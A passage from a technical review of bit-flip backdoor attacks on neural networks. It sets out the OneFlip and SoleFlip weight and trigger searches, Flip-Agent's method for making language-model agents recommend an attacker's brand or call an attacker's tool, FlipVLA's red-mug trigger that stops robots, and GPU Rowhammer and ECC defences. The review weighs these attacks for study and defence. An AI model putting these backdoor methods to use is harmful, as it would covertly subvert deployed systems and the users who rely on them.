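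A single flip can't produce most of these values. Flipping the sign bit doesn't change a weight's size. Flipping a fraction bit increases a weight by at most half, and a weight below 1 stays below 1. Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies an ordinary weight by 2^128, which wrecks the model. Flipping one of the seven lower exponent bits can multiply a weight by 2, 4, 16, 256 or more, but a weight that starts below 1 stays below 2.

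A weight between 1 and 2 has the exponent 01111111. OneFlip therefore looks for positive weights that are one flip short of this pattern, with a 0 at the start of the exponent and exactly one other 0:

| Exponent before the flip | Weight before | The flip multiplies it by |
|---|---|---|
| 01111110 | 0.5 to 1 | 2 |
| 01111101 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 4 |
| 01111011 | 0.0625 to 0.125 | 16 |
| 01110111 | 0.0039 to 0.0078 | 256 |

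Three more patterns occur in weights even closer to zero. A weight of 0.2 doesn't qualify, because its exponent is 01111100 and one flip would leave the weight below 1. In the model that Li and colleagues released with their code, the flip raises a weight from 0.107 to 1.707.

Suitable weights turn out to be common. Li and colleagues counted them in four models:

| Model | Last-layer weights | Eligible weights | Fewest for any class |
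|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5,120 | 789 | 69 |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 22,016 | 1,618 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 51,200 | 6,898 | 51 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 768,000 | 57,574 | 30 |

Every class has some, so the attacker has candidates for any target class.

### Fitting the trigger to the weight

TBT and similar attacks settle on a trigger before they search for bits to flip. With only one flip, that order is risky. The altered weight multiplies the output of a single neuron, and a trigger designed beforehand may not activate that neuron. OneFlip chooses the weight first and then computes a trigger for it:

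1. List the eligible weights.
2. Flip each one in a software copy of the model, and discard it if accuracy on the 1,024 images falls by more than 0.1 percentage points. This allows only one extra error.
3. For each neuron connected to a remaining weight, compute a trigger that strongly activates it.
4. Keep the combinations of weight and trigger that send all 1,024 images to the target class.

In step 3, the attacker blends a pattern Δ into each image x:

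x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The mask m sets how strongly the pattern shows at each pixel. The attacker adjusts m and Δ to minimize

L(f̂(x′), y_t) + λ‖m‖₁

summed over the images. Here f̂ gives the outputs of the second-to-last layer, rescaled so that they add up to 1, and y_t is 1 for the chosen neuron and 0 for all others. The first term falls as the chosen neuron comes to dominate its layer. The second adds up the mask's values, which keeps the trigger faint. Raising λ makes the trigger harder to see but weakens its effect on the neuron. The number of images mattered little. Varying it from 32 to 4,096 changed the neuron's output only slightly.

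Li and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a weight that the flip raises from 0.75 to 1.5 and a trigger that raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10. The neuron's contribution to the target class's score is the product of the two:

| | Original weight, 0.75 | Flipped weight, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image, output 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Image with trigger, output 10 | 7.5 | 15 |

The flip barely affects the clean image's scores, but the image with the trigger gets 15 points. The trigger also changes the scores of other classes, but by less, because the neuron's weights to those classes are smaller. A weight of 10 and an output of 1.5 would give the same 15 points with a weaker trigger, but no single flip turns an ordinary weight into 10.

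The example understates how much the bit flip can matter, because the trigger contributes 7.5 points even without the flip. With the released model's weight of 0.107, an output of 10 would contribute about 1 point before the flip and 17 after it.

Because the attacker chooses the weight first, they also can't freely choose what the trigger looks like. On their website, Li and colleagues describe a thief who puts on special glasses and gets past a face recognition system, but their experiments used only computed patterns blended into image files. To use glasses, an attacker would have to confine the pattern to the area the glasses cover and still activate the right neuron.

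### Results on four models

The success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. The count includes images that already belong to that class, since flipping the bit without adding the trigger gives a rate of 10.24% on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Accuracy lost (points) | Success, trigger alone | Success, trigger and flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
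| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 14.26% | 99.96% |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 4.57% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 1.36% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 0.65% | 99.33% |

Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.6% and an average accuracy loss of 0.06 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the loss is one image in 10,000. Repeating an accuracy test on the running model could expose TBT or ROBBIN, but it would not reveal a loss this small.

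These results cover only weights and triggers that had already passed the attacker's tests, so they don't show how often an eligible weight works. The CIFAR-10 model was rather inaccurate for a ResNet-18, but that doesn't seem to have helped the attack. Li and colleagues repeated it on a variant with 94.46% accuracy, and it succeeded 99.93% of the time.

They also compared OneFlip with three earlier attacks. They adapted two of these, TBT and Dong and colleagues' attack on a single image, to 32-bit weights. TBT needed 2,051 to 2,116 flips and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 4.8 points, and the single-image attack needed 5,219 to 8,254 flips. The third, DeepVenom, was already designed for 32-bit weights and needed only 21 to 39 flips, but it flips bits during fine-tuning.

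The counts in the thousands overstate how many flips a full-precision model requires, though they do show that search methods built for 8-bit weights transfer badly to such models. When gradient descent changes a 32-bit weight slightly, many of its 23 fraction bits flip, and most of those flips have almost no effect. Rounding them away, much as Tol and colleagues did with 8-bit weights, would probably remove most of the flips. Dong and colleagues needed about one flip in their own setting, where the attacker prepares an 8-bit model during training.

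### What happened on real memory

Li and colleagues ran the search offline on a data-centre graphics processor, which took 24 minutes for the CIFAR-10 model and three days for the ImageNet model. They then used Rowhammer on two desktop machines, one with 16 gigabytes of DDR3 memory and one with 32 gigabytes of DDR4. They say the attack worked on both but give no separate success rates for them. Their released code and models reproduce only the offline stage.

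Of the 22,918 flippable cells in the two machines, 11,660 flip from 0 to 1, as OneFlip requires. The cell must also be at the right position within its page. If each machine had half of these 11,660 cells, scattered at random over the 32,768 possible positions, a given weight would have about a 16% chance of a match. The chance of at least one match would be 83% with ten candidate weights and close to 100% with 69, so the large number of eligible weights helps the attacker a great deal.

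Unintended flips are a more serious obstacle. Roy and colleagues reran OneFlip on the three DDR4 modules they had used for ROBBIN. Each cell gives attack success first and clean accuracy second:

| Memory module | Pages with flippable cells | VGG-16 (93.34% accurate before) | ResNet-20 (90.21% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | 77.3% / 75.2% | little damage |
| Micron | 36.7% | 85.6% / 52.5% | 83.2% / 77.7% |
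| Samsung | 60.9% | 70.1% / 66.7% | 66.7% / 64.2% |

Roy and colleagues attribute the damage to extra flips in sign and exponent bits. The worst case is a flip in the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1. This is one of the 32 bits in a weight, and about half of flippable cells turn a 0 into a 1, so a random extra flip has about a 1 in 64 chance of ruining a weight this way. Tol and colleagues saw four extra flips in a page on DDR4, which gives about a 6% chance that at least one of them ruins a weight.

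The rerun may somewhat understate how well OneFlip works. Roy and colleagues used the same memory settings for every attack, and those settings suit ROBBIN because it uses extra flips. An attacker with hundreds of eligible weights could also look for a page with few other flippable cells. Even so, the near-perfect figures are for a model in which exactly one bit changes, and in real memory more bits often flip.

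Li and colleagues consider the practical risk low, because many companies keep their models secret and the attacker's program has to run on the same physical machine as the model. But their website lists servers with graphics processors among the systems at risk. The experiments flipped bits only in ordinary main memory, so they don't show that OneFlip works on weights held in a graphics processor's own memory.

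### Whether the attacker needs a flip at all

An attacker who knows the weights and can alter the input can more simply use an adversarial example, an input with a small computed change that makes an unmodified model give the wrong answer. This attack requires no vulnerable memory and no program on the victim's machine.

Li and colleagues respond that a backdoor uses one trigger for every image, while most adversarial examples each work on only one image. They therefore compared OneFlip with the method in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations* (Hirano and Takemoto, 2019), which computes a single change meant to push any image towards a chosen class. Given the same 1,024 images, this method succeeded on 28.5% to 56.3% of test images, depending on the model, while OneFlip succeeded on more than 99%.

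That gap overstates what the flip contributes. Hirano and Takemoto aimed for almost imperceptible changes, while OneFlip only penalizes a visible trigger, and Li and colleagues don't report holding both methods to the same limit. Other triggers, such as Tao and colleagues' patches and HPT's faint distortion, fooled unmodified CIFAR-10 models about 90% of the time. OneFlip's own triggers rarely fool the model without the flip, but only because they were designed to excite one neuron rather than to fool the original model.

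The comparison also leaves out changes computed for a single image. Someone who edits a photograph before uploading it usually has time to compute such a change, and gains nothing from a trigger that also works on other photographs. The objection seems right for this attacker, and OneFlip adds a lot of work for little benefit.

A universal trigger is more useful to an attacker who can't compute a new change for every input, such as someone tampering with live video, or who wants to share the trigger with people who don't have access to the model. In those cases, the flip makes the attack more reliable. The flip might help most against a model trained to resist adversarial examples, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

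### Checking the model while it runs

Like TBT's creators, Li and colleagues call their attack practically immune to scanners such as Neural Cleanse, which users normally run before deployment. They add that an attacker can flip the bit between later scans and that frequent scans take substantial resources. But the flipped bit stays in memory until the model restarts, so the next scan could find it.

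Scanning also now takes much less computation. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes DFBScanner, a scanner that reads only the last layer and needs no images. It computes statistics on each class's weights, such as their average and the length of the vector they form, and compares them with those of clean models. It detected all 40 backdoors that TBT and HPT had installed in 8-bit CIFAR-10 models and raised no false alarms on 20 clean ones. Each scan took about 0.22 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

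Yu and colleagues did not test OneFlip, but the weight it alters should stand out because it lengthens the weight vector of its class. That length is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If a class has 512 weights of about 0.1 each, the length is 2.26, and raising one weight from 0.107 to 1.707 increases it to 2.83. More simply, a defender could look for a last-layer weight that has risen above 1 since the model was loaded.

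Attackers who control training can evade DFBScanner by leaving the last layer unchanged, which reduced the scanner's detection rate to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on German traffic signs. OneFlip can't evade the scanner this way because it works by changing a last-layer weight. But the scanner must be set up with reference models, and Yu and colleagues used both clean and backdoored ones in their main tests.

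A defender could also filter the inputs. Li and colleagues concede that this may be a problem for OneFlip, since every attack needs an image with the trigger. They suggest borrowing stealthier triggers from other work but do not report testing them.

### Fine-tuning the model

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an attacker who knows only the old ones can't be sure what a flip will do. Li and colleagues trained their four models for five more epochs, in very small steps. They then simulated an attacker who keeps the old triggers and tries the other lower exponent bits of the chosen weights, one at a time.

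| Model | Average success after fine-tuning | Best single result |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 13.29% | 99.88% |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 5.23% | 99.06% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 1.40% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B-16 | 2.15% | 98.89% |

The averages are close to the success rates of the triggers alone, so nearly all of these attempts must have failed. Li and colleagues emphasize the best results, which show that a working combination still exists in every model. An attacker without the new weights would have to find it by flipping one bit after another on the victim's machine and testing each result. Li and colleagues don't report how many attempts this would take.

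But the low averages may also make fine-tuning look more effective than it is. Li and colleagues write in one place that the attacker also tries the original bit, and in another that the extra attempts exclude it. If the averages exclude it, that would explain why they are low. A weight that stays near 0.107 still has the same single 0 in its exponent, so the original flip would still raise it to about 1.7. The other six bits are already 1, and flipping any of them would shrink the weight. A different bit becomes useful only if the weight has moved into another range, for example from 0.49 to 0.51.

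Fine-tuning hardly weakened the triggers. On CIFAR-10, it changed the average neuron output they produced by at most 0.003. The original flip therefore probably survives gentle fine-tuning in many cases, although the paper gives no separate figure for this. Fine-tuning in larger steps, or training a new model from scratch, would be harder for the attacker to overcome.

### One flip in a quantized model

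OneFlip relies on exponent bits, which 8-bit integers don't have. Three of its creators adapted the idea to quantized models in an attack called SoleFlip. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) tested it on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, using several architectures, including a vision transformer. On average, the attack succeeded 98.9% of the time and reduced accuracy by 0.0%.

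Other recent attacks on quantized models have needed far more flips. In *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon*, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked quantized vision transformers by changing scale factors, the step sizes that convert stored integers into weights. They exceeded 90% success on every model they tested with 50 flips, spaced 4 kilobytes apart to suit the memory.

Like OneFlip, SoleFlip identifies a weight, generates a trigger for it and needs one memory cell that flips from 0 to 1. The flip's effect depends on the weight's format. In an 8-bit weight, it can add at most 64 steps, because turning on the sign bit would make the weight negative. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.05 could rise to 0.69.

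The narrow range of 8-bit weights also helps the attacker. No unintended flip can produce an extremely large weight, and the altered weight does not have to be the largest in its layer, so a search for unusually large weights would be less likely to find it. Li, Luo and Zeng used the same two machines and 22,918 flippable cells as in the OneFlip experiments, and found that the cells could still be flipped after a restart.

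They also ran Neural Cleanse on models that already contained the backdoor. In their pictures, the trigger it reconstructed for the target class looks much like those for five untouched classes, and they conclude that Neural Cleanse can't reliably detect SoleFlip. The pictures alone are weak evidence for this, because Neural Cleanse compares the triggers' sizes, not their appearance. But the conclusion is plausible, since untouched classes can have natural backdoors that are as easy to trigger as a planted one.

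## Bit-flip attacks on language-model agents and robots

OneFlip and SoleFlip target models that take one input and return one answer, whereas a language-model agent works in several steps. To find sneakers, for example, it might write a search query, send it to a shop's website, read the results and then recommend a pair. *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Flip-Agent as the first bit-flip attack on such systems. The attack uses up to 50 flips, which the paper reports only in software, not in real memory.

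### Why the older methods do poorly on agents

TBT and its successors choose which bits to flip by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the final answer. In an agent, that calculation fails whenever the model calls an outside tool, such as a shop's search engine, because gradients can't be computed through it. Many older attacks also concentrate on the final classification layer, an approach that doesn't carry over to agents.

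The older attacks also depend on a trigger computed to suit the flipped bits. Flip-Agent's attacker can't edit the user's request or the text that passes between steps, so the trigger has to be a word that occurs naturally, such as "sneakers". This makes the search harder, but the attacker doesn't need access to the input, as most bit-flip backdoors require. The attacker relies on ordinary customers to set off the backdoor by accident, which was a risk for the attacker with a sunglasses trigger.

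### Changing the answer or the choice of tool

Flip-Agent can change the agent's final answer or its choice of tools. In the paper's example of a changed answer, a user asks for sneakers and the agent recommends Adidas sneakers. The trigger can also appear midway through a task, for instance when a search returns a list of brands that includes Adidas.

The attacker can interfere with the agent's use of tools, for example by making it search Alibaba instead of Walmart, while leaving the final recommendation unchanged. The attacker's preferred platform gains traffic and can collect customers' queries. A customer would see nothing wrong, so a defender would have to check the record of which tools the agent called.

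Flip-Agent gets round the broken calculation by attacking only the step that receives the trigger. It looks for flips that reduce

L = L_stage + γL_att + ηL_tf

L_stage is small when the step produces the attacker's words on inputs with the trigger and its usual output on other inputs. L_att trains the model to attend to the trigger, which is easily lost in a long text. L_tf keeps the rest of the step's output in its normal format so that the next step can still use it. γ and η weight the last two terms, and both are 1 in the experiments.

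The search then picks out the most influential weights. It computes the gradient g of L for every weight and sets a threshold:

κ = median(|g|) + 0.5 × (max(|g|) − median(|g|))

If the median were 0.01 and the largest gradient 1.01, the threshold would be 0.51, and very few weights would have gradients above it. The search takes up to 50 of those weights, starting with the largest gradients, tries flipping each weight's 8 bits one at a time, and keeps the flip that reduces L most. It repeats this until it reaches the limit, and tries the less influential weights only when no flip in the first group reduces L. The attacker needs 25 sample requests with the trigger and 25 without.

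### Results on shopping and tool use

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested the changed answers on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the changed tools on ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require outside services. Each test used six language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and 8-bit weights. Attack success is the share of inputs with the trigger for which the agent chose the attacker's brand or tool. Agreement is the share of inputs for which the altered agent gave the same final output as the original. On WebShop, agreement covers only inputs without the trigger.

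| Attack | Attack success | Agreement with the original agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, trigger in the request | 92.6–99.2% | 90–100% |
| Changed answer, trigger midway | 22.2–94.4% | 75–95% |
| Changed tool | 67.3–100% | 90–98% |

A trigger that appears midway is much less reliable. It worked 94.4% of the time on AgentLM-7B but only 22.2% on a DeepSeek model. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the length of the text the model reads at that stage, which for one Llama model could be more than seven times as long as the user's request.

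The tests were probably small, since all six success rates for the midway trigger are multiples of 1/18 and every agreement figure on WebShop is a multiple of 1/20. If there were only 18 test requests with the trigger, 22.2% means four successes. The paper also doesn't report how often the original agents would have chosen the attacker's brand anyway.

With the trigger in the request, TBT succeeded 0% to 55.6% of the time, TrojViT 61.2% to 83.5%, and Flip-S, the attack on scale factors from *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon*, 61.1% to 88.9%. None of the three could generate its own trigger, so the comparison shows how they perform under an agent's restrictions, not how well they perform the task they were designed for.

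One set of the paper's success rates may be a copying error. Removing L_att from Flip-Agent lowered its success rates on all six models to exactly those listed for Flip-S, and six matches to a tenth of a percentage point are very unlikely to be chance. Either the benefit of L_att or Flip-Agent's advantage over Flip-S is therefore uncertain.

The attacker seems to have many bits to choose from. When the researchers made the 100 most useful bits impossible to flip, the attack used others and still succeeded at least 90.5% of the time. Having alternatives would help on a real chip, where most cells can't be flipped, but the researchers didn't apply a real chip's limits to the search. *TFL*, the earlier attack on language models, also offers little hardware evidence.

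### A mug that stops a robot

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attacks vision-language-action models, which control a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The trigger is a visible object. The model predicts the next eight actions at once, and each action is seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

In FlipVLA, the attacker has white-box access, flips bits in the finished model and puts a particular object, such as a red mug, where the robot's camera can see it. The robot should then fail at its task, but work normally when the object is absent. The attacker doesn't choose which wrong movement the robot makes. Wenger and colleagues also used real objects as triggers, but they had to poison the training data, whereas FlipVLA requires no training.

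The attack relies on features the model already has. Zhao and colleagues found that a few of the model's internal channels (single outputs of a layer) are enough to determine whether the object is in view. They also found that large disturbances in the early layers ruin the robot's movements, while silencing any one of 4,096 channels in the part that processes images barely changes the movements. An attacker can therefore take over one channel with little effect on normal operation.

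### The selector and the amplifier

FlipVLA changes two neighbouring layers with a function called GELU between them. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. The attack has two parts, which Zhao and colleagues call the selector and the amplifier.

The selector is one channel in the earlier layer, altered to respond to the object. The model divides its two camera images into 512 small patches, and the channel computes a response for each:

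z = w · h + b

where h holds the features of the patch, w the channel's 8,704 weights and b its bias. The attacker wants a response of at least 4.5 on some patch that shows the object, and −5 or less on every background patch. The search minimizes

L_positive + λL_supp

L_positive penalizes weak responses to the object, and L_supp penalizes responses to anything else. Each penalty is the square of the shortfall divided by the size of the goal. If the response to the mug reaches only 3, the penalty is (1.5 / 4.5)² = 0.11. For a background patch at −2, it is (3 / 5)² = 0.36. The number λ, normally 3, makes the search put more weight on suppressing responses to the background.

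Each weight has 16 bits, which gives 139,280 possible flips. The search tries them all, keeps the best one and repeats until it has made 60 flips.

The amplifier is a single weight in the later layer that multiplies the selector's output. Flipping up to eight of this weight's bits turns the selector's response into a large disturbance of the robot's actions. The search picks the weight and flips that most increase the average difference between the altered and original action numbers when the object is present.

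Suppose, for illustration, that the flips raise this weight from 0.02 to 50:

| | Selector's response | After GELU | Contribution, weight 0.02 | Contribution, weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with the mug | 4.5 | about 4.5 | 0.09 | 225 |
| Background patch | −5 | about −0.0000014 | almost 0 | −0.00007 |

The search for the amplifier ignores clean images because the selector and GELU have already reduced the signal from the background to almost nothing.

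To trace how the disturbance spreads, Zhao and colleagues restored parts of the original model's activity. Attention relies on sets of numbers called keys, and restoring the original keys for the image patches in the first attention layer almost eliminated the change in the robot's actions. After that layer, most of the effect was in the positions that represent text, although the attack had altered only the image processing. The mug apparently disrupts the robot by changing the image information that reaches the model's text positions.

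### Results in simulation

Zhao and colleagues tested two models, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7, on four suites of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. Each cell gives the share of tasks the robot completed before and after the 68 flips. "Other objects" means scenes with added objects but no trigger.

| Model and suite | Trigger visible | Other objects | Clean scene | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
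| OpenVLA-OFT, Spatial | 97.18% → 9.86% | 97.87% → 92.73% | 97.60% → 98.00% | 90.22% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 90.02% → 1.00% | 90.04% → 89.21% | 96.20% → 96.00% | 98.68% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 96.61% → 0% | 97.84% → 97.37% | 99.50% → 98.50% | 98.99% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Long | 75.50% → 2.00% | 77.00% → 71.00% | 95.00% → 94.50% | 96.84% |
| GR00T N1.7, Spatial | 95.00% → 7.50% | 97.00% → 96.25% | 96.50% → 97.00% | 92.58% |
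| GR00T N1.7, Goal | 88.50% → 5.00% | 90.75% → 92.00% | 98.00% → 96.50% | 92.91% |
| GR00T N1.7, Object | 97.00% → 0% | 98.50% → 97.75% | 98.50% → 99.00% | 100% |
| GR00T N1.7, Long | 77.50% → 5.50% | 82.75% → 79.75% | 90.00% → 91.00% | 93.94% |

The attack's success rate is the relative drop in completed tasks when the trigger is visible, multiplied by the share of clean performance that survives, with a maximum of 100%. OpenVLA-OFT failed every Object task with the trigger in view, but the attack scored 98.99% because the model also lost one point on clean scenes. The largest clean loss in any test was 1.5 points.

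Dividing the work between a selector and an amplifier seems to matter a great deal. A search that flipped the same number of bits in the same layers without this division scored 0.26%.

### How selective the trigger is

To test what the altered model reacts to, Zhao and colleagues placed mugs of seven colours in the scene, upright and upside down and at several angles. The table gives the lowest and highest completion rates across those angles for OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial tasks.

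| Mug colour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Red (trigger) | 0–1.85% |
| Orange | 64.85–82.85% |
| Purple | 80.55–93.50% |
| Yellow | 92.15–98.15% |
| Green | 94.45–97.65% |
| Blue | 94.90–99.10% |
| Cyan | 96.75–99.10% |

A red mug nearly always makes the robot fail. A green one rarely does, and some of those failures are probably ordinary mistakes, since the unaltered model also failed about 2% of the time with other objects in view. Orange mugs cause failure in 17% to 35% of attempts, even though the search had apparently used them as examples to ignore. This is presumably because orange is close to red.

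The robot still completed 81.25% to 100% of tasks with other red objects in the scene, so colour alone doesn't set off the backdoor. It also completed 94.44% of tasks with a blue mug next to a red box. The model therefore responds to something close to "red mug" rather than to redness and a mug shape appearing separately. A red mug at half the normal size still gave an attack success rate of 81.03%.

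This selectivity keeps the backdoor hidden in tests without a red mug, but red mugs are common. Anyone who left one on the table would stop the robot, and an operator who noticed the pattern could reproduce it easily.

### Sixty flips in about five pages

Zhao and colleagues simulated the robots and do not report flipping bits in real memory. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes how Rowhammer can flip bits in a graphics processor's memory, but FlipVLA would be very hard to carry out with Rowhammer.

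The selector's weights take up about 17 kilobytes. If the computer stores them side by side, as it normally would, the 60 flips fall in about five pages of memory, or 12 per page. Tol and colleagues estimated only a 3% chance of finding a page where even two chosen bits can be flipped. The amplifier's flips would be even harder to make, since a single weight can require eight. A version with 30 flips in the selector also worked, but it would still need about six per page.

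Unintended flips would also be a problem. When Zhao and colleagues flipped 68 random bits for comparison, the robot failed every task, with or without the trigger. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, 100 random flips had hardly affected an image classifier. The number format probably explains the difference, since the classifier had 8-bit integer weights and the robot's 16-bit weights have exponent bits. 68 random flips have about a 99% chance of hitting at least one weight's highest exponent bit.

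### Damage that carries over to related models

Random bit flips that make a robot fail every task cause damage but don't install a backdoor. This kind of damage needs no trigger, and an attacker may be able to cause it without knowing the model's weights.

*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) examines vision-language models, which developers often build by adding image processing to a public language model. The combined model keeps the language model's layout, although its weights may have changed, so an attacker could search the public model for damaging bits and flip the bits at the same positions in the combined model.

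The researchers used five search methods to choose 64 bits each in three public language models. They flipped one bit at a time in software, first in the language model and then in three vision-language models built on it, without searching again. They left physical flips out of the study. The table shows two of the methods, AttentionBreaker and the progressive search from *Bit-Flip Attack*, and counts the bits that cost a model at least half its accuracy:

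| Language model | Search method | In the language model | In the vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AttentionBreaker | 62 of 64 | 62–63 |
| Mistral-7B | Progressive search | 44 of 64 | 33–46 |
| Llama-2-7B | AttentionBreaker | 1 of 64 | 64 |
| Llama-2-7B | Progressive search | 0 of 64 | 2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | AttentionBreaker | 0 of 64 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Progressive search | 3 of 64 | 5–6 |

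On Mistral, nearly all the bits that AttentionBreaker found were as harmful in the related models as in the original. The apparently far greater damage to the related models in the Llama row is probably an effect of the tests. The language models answered multiple-choice questions with four options, and Llama's normal accuracy was 47.1%. Guessing would give 25%, a relative loss of 47%, so even a ruined model's loss would usually fall just short of the threshold. The vision-language models answered open questions, where a ruined model scores close to zero. Another measure supports this reading, since with 61 of the 64 flips, Llama became extremely poor at predicting ordinary text.

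The danger varies widely between models and search methods. Flipping the 64 bits that one method found in Llama did little harm anywhere, and Gemma resisted most of the flips. Wang, Larson and colleagues suspect that Gemma has fewer extreme internal values, but haven't tested this.

### General damage and backdoors

These results loosen the requirement for white-box access, but only for sabotage. The attacker in this study knows which public model the victim started from, but not the victim's current weights. A backdoor depends much more closely on the exact weights. FlipVLA's selector, for example, works only if 60 flips together push one channel above 4.5 for a mug and below −5 for everything else. The study gives no reason to think that such a backdoor would still work on a related model. Even Groan, the attack on partly private models, requires the exact weights of the public part.

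General damage is also easier to notice. Many of the flips made a model give the same output, such as a blank line, to most questions. A defender who checks only accuracy can miss milder cases. At least 14 flips in Llama reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth, even though they made more than half of its answers identical. When one answer dominated after flips from the progressive search, it was usually "A". A defender should look at how answers are distributed as well as how many are right.

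Flip-Agent and FlipVLA count as backdoors because the changed behaviour depends on a condition the attacker chose. FlipVLA fits this definition slightly less well, since its attacker aims for failure in general rather than a particular action. Zhao and colleagues also cite research on a different kind of bit-flip attack, which weakens a language model's safety behaviour in general and needs no trigger.

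### The research behind CNN's report

On 29 October 2026, CNN reported on research by the security company Eclypsium in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026). The company's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes the research as a partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA to show how an attack on the underlying computers could affect a model's reasoning.

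Eclypsium gave two demonstrations, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said such an attack takes less than a minute and that users wouldn't notice it.

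Unlike Rowhammer, this attack requires access to either a data processing unit, a processor that handles a server's data traffic, or the controller that administrators use to manage the server remotely (Kalaycı, 2026, *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*). Certain protections must also be off. The attacker can then read and rewrite the machine's memory directly from the data processing unit, without having to find flippable cells or worry about unintended flips. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them.

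As reported, neither demonstration used a trigger, and both resemble attacks that change the answer to a chosen question more than they resemble backdoors. But Eclypsium also warns that a subtle change could have a backdoor-like effect, leading a model to write a specific insecure pattern into computer code (quoted in Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*).

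Bit-flip attacks exploit the same weakness. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium on an "integrity gap" between the model that someone verified and loaded and the one producing answers. The attacker Eclypsium describes also fits the assumptions of Flip-Agent and FlipVLA better than a Rowhammer attacker does, because both papers assume that the attacker can change any chosen bit and no others. Someone who can write to memory directly could do that, but they would already control much of the machine and wouldn't be limited to 50 or 68 bits.

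## Protecting weights in memory

A model that passes every test before release can still change in memory while it is running, so its operator has to keep that copy intact or at least notice when it changes. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs) with their own memory, separate from the main memory in which OneFlip and ROBBIN flipped bits. Before 2025, nobody had publicly shown that Rowhammer worked on GPU memory.

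### One flip on a graphics card

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) tested three NVIDIA cards in *GPUHammer*. They found eight flippable cells on the A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The search covered four memory banks (independent blocks of rows) and took about 30 hours per bank. They found no flips on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

They then attacked five ImageNet classifiers that stored each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. They tried four of the eight cells, with 50 attempts per model for each cell. Two of the cells lined up with the highest exponent bit of a weight. Flipping that bit in one weight reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits and never changed a model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points. These are the worst results from the 50 attempts, but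 with one of the harmful cells, eight attempts were enough to eliminate more than 99% of the models' accuracy on average.

This attack damages a model without installing a backdoor. It has no trigger and affects every input, so a user would notice the damage at once. To install a backdoor such as OneFlip's, an attacker must flip one of certain bits in certain weights, and eight flippable cells give the attacker little choice of which bits to flip.

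The attack also requires the attacker's program and the victim's to take turns on the same card and keep data in the same memory bank. The experiment relied on a memory manager that reuses freed memory predictably, and on error-correcting code (ECC) being off. Lin and colleagues note that some cloud set-ups let customers take turns on a card. Giving each customer separate memory channels, or a whole card, prevents the attack.

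NVIDIA responded by recommending ECC. Its July 2025 notice, quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026), cited the researchers' finding that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem". On the A6000, ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and, according to Lin and colleagues, reduced memory capacity by 6.25%.

### How ECC repairs a flip

ECC stores extra bits with each block of data. A toy version protects four data bits with four extra ones. Bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data. Bits 1, 2 and 4 are check bits, and each belongs to a group:

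| Check bit | Its group |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bits 1, 3, 5 and 7 |
| 2 | Bits 2, 3, 6 and 7 |
| 4 | Bits 4, 5, 6 and 7 |

When the computer writes data, it sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of 1s. It then sets bit 8 so that the whole block does too. For example, the data 1011 becomes 01100110. When the hardware reads the block, it counts the 1s in each group again. If a single bit has flipped, the positions of the check bits whose groups are now odd add up to the position of the flipped bit.

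| Flipped bits | Odd groups | Whole block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 4 | Odd | 1 + 4 = 5, so the hardware restores bit 5 |
| 5 and 6 | 1 and 2 | Even | The hardware detects an error but can't locate it |
| 5, 6 and 7 | 4 | Odd | The hardware "repairs" bit 4 and returns 1100 |

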